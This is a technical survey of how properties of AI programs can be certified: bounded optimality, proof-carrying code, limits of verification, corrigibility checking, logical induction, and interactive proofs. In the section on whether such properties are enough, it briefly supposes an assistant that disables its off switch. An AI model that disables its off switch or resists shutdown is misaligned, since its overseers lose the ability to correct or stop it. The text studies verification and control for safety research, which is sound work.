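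A good bound therefore keeps the limits that matter most and drops those that make the calculation hard. For an environment with a short list of states, a designer can assume that the agent sees the state, then compute the best value in polynomial time. Even this calculation may be intractable if the environment is described compactly, and the designer then needs a simpler bound that is still close enough to be useful.

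Good bounds are easy to find in route planning, because no road between two towns is shorter than the straight line. If a program has found a route of 105 kilometres and can show that every alternative is at least 100 kilometres long, its route is at most 5 per cent longer than the shortest. Thayer and Ruml, in *Faster Than Weighted A∗*, study search methods that stop as soon as they can guarantee a solution within a chosen factor of the optimum. They note that the standard method usually returns better routes than its guarantee requires. Such a certificate covers only the length of the route. If a driver is waiting at a junction, the designer must also count the time the program takes to find the route.

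### The best program anyone knows

When no useful upper bound is available, Das proposes using the best known program as the working standard. Das accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but thinks designers of complex agents will usually be unable to reach it or prove that they have. Das argues that they should instead choose the program they would use if they had to let it act for them in that domain. For example, someone modelling a financial market should give the simulated traders the best available trading program, rather than assume they are perfectly rational or follow an arbitrary rule of thumb.

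Designers can use sampling to test whether a program meets this standard, since it only requires comparisons between existing programs. But the test gives no information about undiscovered programs, as the history of the fast Fourier transform shows. An upper bound is most informative alongside the best known program's performance, because the unknown optimum lies between the two. Finding a better program or proving a tighter bound narrows that range.

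Das also recommends comparing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible, because the designer's beliefs about the environment may be wrong. Researchers often study whether a learning method eventually finds the best behaviour, but an agent also loses utility from the mistakes it makes while learning. A method with a better final result may therefore be worse for an agent with a short life.

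Certification is more complicated when an agent has many tasks. The best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer might use all of the memory, but an agent that also has to hold conversations and book flights must divide it. The best program for all the tasks may be worse at each one than a specialist on the same machine. Das suggests that this could explain why some human rules of thumb look irrational when psychologists study them one task at a time. A designer who tests a general agent on chess alone may reject the program that is best across all its tasks.

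## Can properties other than performance be certified instead?

A designer may want to know that a program never deletes a user's files, always stops when told to, or reasons consistently. These properties don't depend on how the program compares with others, so they can be proved without considering any other program the machine could run. Checking such a property may be impossible for an arbitrary program but easy for one whose author supplies a proof.

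### Programs that carry their own proofs

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to operating systems. The core of an operating system, called the kernel, sometimes has to run code from untrusted sources. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the kernel has a published safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory the code may change. The code's author attaches a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

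Suppose a program loops through a table with 100 entries and must never write outside it. The proof can include the statement that the position counter is between 0 and 99 whenever the program writes. The checker confirms that this holds on the first pass through the loop, and that if it holds on one pass, it holds on the next. This check takes little more work than reading the code, though finding the right statement may take ingenuity.

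Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the kernel only checks whether a given text is a valid proof about a given program, which takes a finite number of steps. It does not have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. If the proof is missing or wrong, the kernel rejects the program, even if the program is safe.

Any checker that never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows how to build such a safe program for any of these checkers. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and does something forbidden if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a proof, the program would be unsafe, so the checker never accepts one. The search therefore goes on forever, and the program is safe. The program is only a constant number of bits longer than the checker.

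Nobody needs to run that program, so rejecting it does no harm. But a crude checker can also reject many ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "accept a program only if it contains no forbidden operation" on every machine of a simple kind. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

Some requirements allow a checker to accept every program that meets them. Pérez-Acle proved that, for requirements about visible behaviour, this is possible exactly when a finite record of events can establish that a program complies and an algorithm can list all such records. "Makes a backup before changing anything" qualifies, because nothing the program does afterwards can change that. "Never deletes a file" doesn't, because the next step might delete one. Neither does "answers every request", because a finite record covers only finitely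 many requests.

A time limit makes all these requirements decidable, but checking them can still be slow. Suppose a checker always correctly determines whether a program misbehaves within $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle constructs a short program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Since the checker is always correct, it must take so long that the program runs out of time before it can do the opposite. So for some programs, checking takes about as long as running them for $T$ steps. Attached proofs can't remove this difficulty for every program unless NP contains every problem solvable in exponential time.

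### Assembling an agent from verified parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, assume a judge function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for an arbitrary AI program whether the judge would accept its output on every input. They therefore recommend building AI systems from a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, combined only by operations that provably preserve it. An algorithm can list every system built this way.

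Their main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. If its inputs are $L$ bits long, a designer can check the whole network by running it and the judge on all $2^L$ inputs. For 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images, that is about $10^{236}$ runs. A fast exact method that works for every network is unlikely to exist, since *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a proof by Agarwal that checking a nontrivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for such networks.

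Melo and colleagues write that guaranteeing halting makes other properties decidable too, but this also requires a limit on input length. Without one, the argument about the button-pressing agent applies again, this time to a program that takes a number $n$ and gives a wrong answer only if a Turing machine $T$ halts within $n$ steps.

They also describe running the judge on each output and replacing any output it rejects with an acceptable default, which takes less computation. If the network and the judge always halt, the combined system's output passes the judge on every input, though the system may achieve this by always giving the default.

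An agent runs its network in a loop, and the loop may never end even if each pass through the network does. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned and that their article restates established theorems.

Combining safe parts can also produce an unsafe whole. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, give an example with two agents. The first only sends the number 7. The second runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7, and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, but together they are unsafe. If the second agent instead runs the program only when it receives an 8, the pair is safe. Franco and Gershenson prove that there is no list of agents for which a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. A designer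 who assembles an agent from verified parts therefore also needs to prove something about how the parts connect, such as a limit on the messages one part can send to another.

### Checking an agent over a limited period

A designer who receives an agent without a proof can still examine its behaviour over a fixed number of steps. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) studies this for corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

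Nayebi's next theorem is that the problem becomes easy over a limited horizon. If the number of steps is polynomial in the length of the agent's and environment's descriptions, a randomised algorithm is supposed to decide in polynomial time whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero. The proof does not establish this, because its algorithm runs the agent many times and reports "safe" if the estimated violation rate is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass.

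A general argument casts doubt on the theorem as stated. Suppose an agent assigns random values to the variables of a logical formula and misbehaves if those values make the formula true. Its chance of misbehaving is exactly zero if and only if the formula has no solution. An algorithm that could always recognise a zero chance would therefore solve satisfiability, and every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm.

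Sampling can, however, show that violations are rare, just as it can show that a program usually succeeds. A tester needs about 6.9 million runs without a violation to claim with 99.9 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below one in a million.

To rule out violations completely, a tester who can only observe an agent's responses may have to try every situation it can reach. Franco and Gershenson consider agents that remember the last $L$ entries of their history, each with one of $B + 1$ values. They construct an agent that passes through every possible memory before repeating one. Changing its response to any one of these memories could make it dangerous, so a tester needs at least

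$$(B+1)^L + L - 1$$

observations. With ten values and 20 entries, this is about $10^{20}$, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion observations a second. Reading the agent's code may not help, because the problem can be PSPACE-complete even for a single known agent.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a general theorem that no procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and tractably. Proof-carrying code is incomplete because it rejects safe programs that lack a proof. Exhaustive checking is intractable, and sampling is fallible because it can miss rare violations. Certification of an agent's abilities is similarly limited. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if some agents count as generally intelligent and others don't, no algorithm can determine which ones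 do from their descriptions.

### Consistent beliefs without unlimited computation

Another kind of standard concerns how a program reasons. Savage's gambler must bet on a remote digit of π. The digit already follows from what the gambler knows, so standard probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1 for each possible value. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners that have not had time to work out the answer.

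Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements while a slow process proves theorems. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Traders, which are strategies computable in polynomial time, buy and sell at these prices. We value a trader's holdings in every "world", a way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days and worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit it.

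For example, suppose that about one digit of π in ten is a 7 and that no fast program can predict which. If the reasoner kept pricing "the $n$th digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share for each digit, receiving 20 cents a share and paying out 10 on average, and its profits would grow without limit. The reasoner's probabilities must therefore approach 10 per cent. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that using worlds, instead of paying traders only when a proof appears, also lets statements that nobody can prove or disprove keep probabilities above zero.

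Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets this criterion by setting prices against all the traders at once. On day $n$, it takes the first $n$ traders on a list, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders into those of a single firm, with smaller weights for traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements are true.

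With only one statement, such a price is easy to find, because a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change:

- If the firm would still buy at $1, the price is $1, since a share can never be worth more.
- If the firm would still sell at $0, the price is $0, since a share can never be worth less.
- Otherwise, the firm's order passes through zero at some price in between. The algorithm chooses that price, and the firm does not trade.

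A fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices also exist for many statements at once. The algorithm approximates them closely enough that the firm can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, or $1 in total. If some trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it copies a fixed fraction of that trader's orders. Since the firm's gains are bounded, no trader can exploit the market.

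The criterion applies only in the limit because it allows traders any finite profit. A reasoner could set absurd prices for the first billion days and still satisfy it, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs. A logical inductor also doesn't choose actions, or even which question to think about next.

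### Decisions by auction

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends this approach to decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In each round it chooses an option and estimates the reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward for it. To meet the criterion, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, and may ignore that hypothesis's promises only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further behind what was promised.

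An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, which shrinks over time but slowly enough that the total grows without limit.

Suppose the winning bid in round $t$ is $b_t$, the reward is $r_t$, and the allowances paid up to round $T$ add up to $A_T$. Since no hypothesis can bid more than it has, the total amount of money never falls below zero:

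$$A_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t - b_t) \geq 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(b_t - r_t) \leq \frac{A_T}{T}$$

The agent uses the winning bid as its estimate, so its average overestimate is at most $A_T/T$, which shrinks to zero. The second part of the criterion holds because a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid but does not win must have less than 1 unit of money. If this keeps happening while its allowances grow without limit, it must have lost an unlimited amount of money in the rounds it won.

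This gives a guarantee about value. Suppose some efficient hypothesis always finds an option worth at least 0.6, so its promises never fail. The agent's estimate must then eventually be at least 0.6 in every round. Since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also approach at least 0.6.

That may take a very long time. Suppose hypothesis number $i$ receives an allowance of $2^{-i}/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$. After a million rounds, the average overestimate is at most 0.002. But if an established hypothesis keeps bidding 0.5, hypothesis number 50 needs about $2^{96}$ rounds to accumulate enough allowance to outbid it, a delay that corresponds to the constant factor in universal search.

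Each promise also concerns only the current reward, so an agent can satisfy the criterion even if one of its tests permanently ruins its later choices. The criterion also doesn't determine how well several such agents do together. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a game theory result that many different outcomes are stable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two agents could settle on cooperating for 3 points a round or on defecting for 1.

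### Questioning a more powerful prover

A designer can also get help from a more powerful computer without having to trust it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes an interactive proof as an exchange between a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power and a powerful prover that may give false answers to the verifier's questions.

Suppose a prover claims that a program makes no mistakes in any of $2^{100}$ situations, described by 100 on-off variables. If a short formula determines which answers are mistakes, the verifier can turn it into a polynomial that equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The claim is then that the polynomial's values over all the situations add up to zero. The verifier tests this one variable at a time:

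1. The prover adds up the values over every variable except the first and sends the result, a polynomial in that variable.
2. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier replaces the first variable with a random number and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there in the same way.
4. After 100 rounds every variable has a number, and the verifier calculates the final value itself.

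If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at 100 points at most, so evaluating them at a random number almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. If the calculation uses remainders modulo a prime larger than $2^{100}$, the prover's chance of passing all 100 rounds is less than one in $10^{26}$.

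Fortnow and three co-authors published this method in 1990, and Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in PSPACE. If a polynomial amount of memory is enough to calculate a program's value $V$, it is also enough to compare the program with each of its rivals in turn, so the question "is this program the best?" is in PSPACE. A designer could then verify the answer through an interactive proof in polynomial time, even if no short written certificate exists, but the prover may need exponential time.

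*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes how Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues applied interactive proofs to machine learning in 2021. Their verifier needs a rule that is nearly as accurate as the best in a given class, but has too little data to learn one itself. It can estimate a proposed rule's accuracy by sampling. The prover can help with the harder part, which is checking that no other rule in the class is much better.

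Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a machine's temperature reaches some threshold, and the prover claims that every threshold is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time. Its evidence is that 10 per cent of readings are below 40 degrees and come from faulty machines, while another 10 per cent are at or above 60 degrees and come from sound ones. A threshold of 40 or more misses every fault in the first group, and a lower threshold raises a false alarm for every reading in the second. To check the claim, the verifier only has to estimate these two frequencies. If the proposed threshold is wrong 12 per cent of the time, it is within two percentage points of the best.

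Goldwasser and colleagues found a class of rules for which verification needs roughly the square root of the number of examples that learning needs. For another class, they found that verification needs almost as many examples as learning does. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) extends the definitions to quantum computers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a verifier with two competing provers, only one of which is honest.

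### Are such properties enough?

A program that never does anything satisfies most safety policies. Requiring a program to answer every request excludes that one, but not one that answers with nonsense. By Pérez-Acle's theorem, this requirement is also harder to certify than a prohibition.

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. If a careless overseer approves everything, a corrigible assistant given a harmful task asks for permission, receives it and does the harm. An assistant that isn't corrigible might disable its off switch and then do something useful. Nayebi's proposed agent is beneficial on average if its overseer always stops it when it is about to do more harm than good. Checking the agent's program can't confirm that assumption, because it concerns the overseer.

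Near-optimal performance doesn't guarantee safety either. A program within 0.01 of the best could fail completely in one episode out of a hundred. More generally, if each failure lowers utility by at least $\Delta$ compared with a safe alternative, a program within $\varepsilon$ of the best fails with probability at most $\varepsilon/\Delta$.

Nayebi uses this argument to build safety into an agent's utility function. The function gives the most weight to waiting for human approval, followed by keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. In a one-step game, if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy satisfies the first four requirements. If the policy is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}}$ below the optimum and the learned utility is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}}$, the chance of a violation is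 at most

$$(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\mathrm{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is a minimum loss of utility from one kind of violation. The multi-step version is much more restrictive. Adjusting the weights can satisfy its conditions only if the agent values a reward at the next step less than half as much as the same reward now. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

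Large penalties also make value harder to measure. If the penalty for a failure is 1,000 times the value of an ordinary episode, Hoeffding's inequality requires about a million times as many test episodes for the same precision, or 38 billion instead of 38,000. It is therefore often better to prove that the worst failures cannot happen and use sampling only for ordinary performance. This works only for failures the designer can define precisely enough for a proof.

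| Property | Who checks it | Cost | What it implies about value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a safety policy, with proof attached | The user's proof checker | Low for the user; the author has to find the proof | Nothing; an idle program passes | Safe programs without a proof; harms outside the policy |
| Every output satisfies a judge | The judge, while the program runs | One run of the judge per output | Nothing; the program may always give the default answer | Harm that arises only from several outputs or agents together |
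| Rarely misbehaves within a fixed number of steps | A tester who runs the agent | About 6.9 million clean runs for a rate below one in a million | Nothing | Rarer violations and anything later |
| No fast trader can exploit its beliefs | A mathematician, once for the algorithm | Impractical to run | Nothing directly; it does not choose actions | Its beliefs on any particular day |
| Bounded inductive rationality | A mathematician, once for the algorithm | Running a growing list of hypotheses | Long-run average reward at least matches what any efficient hypothesis can reliably promise | Early mistakes; effects on later choices |
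| A claim about a model, proved interactively | A weak verifier questioning a strong prover | Low for the verifier; possibly exponential for the prover | Whatever the claim states, which can include optimality | Errors in the description of the environment or in the data |
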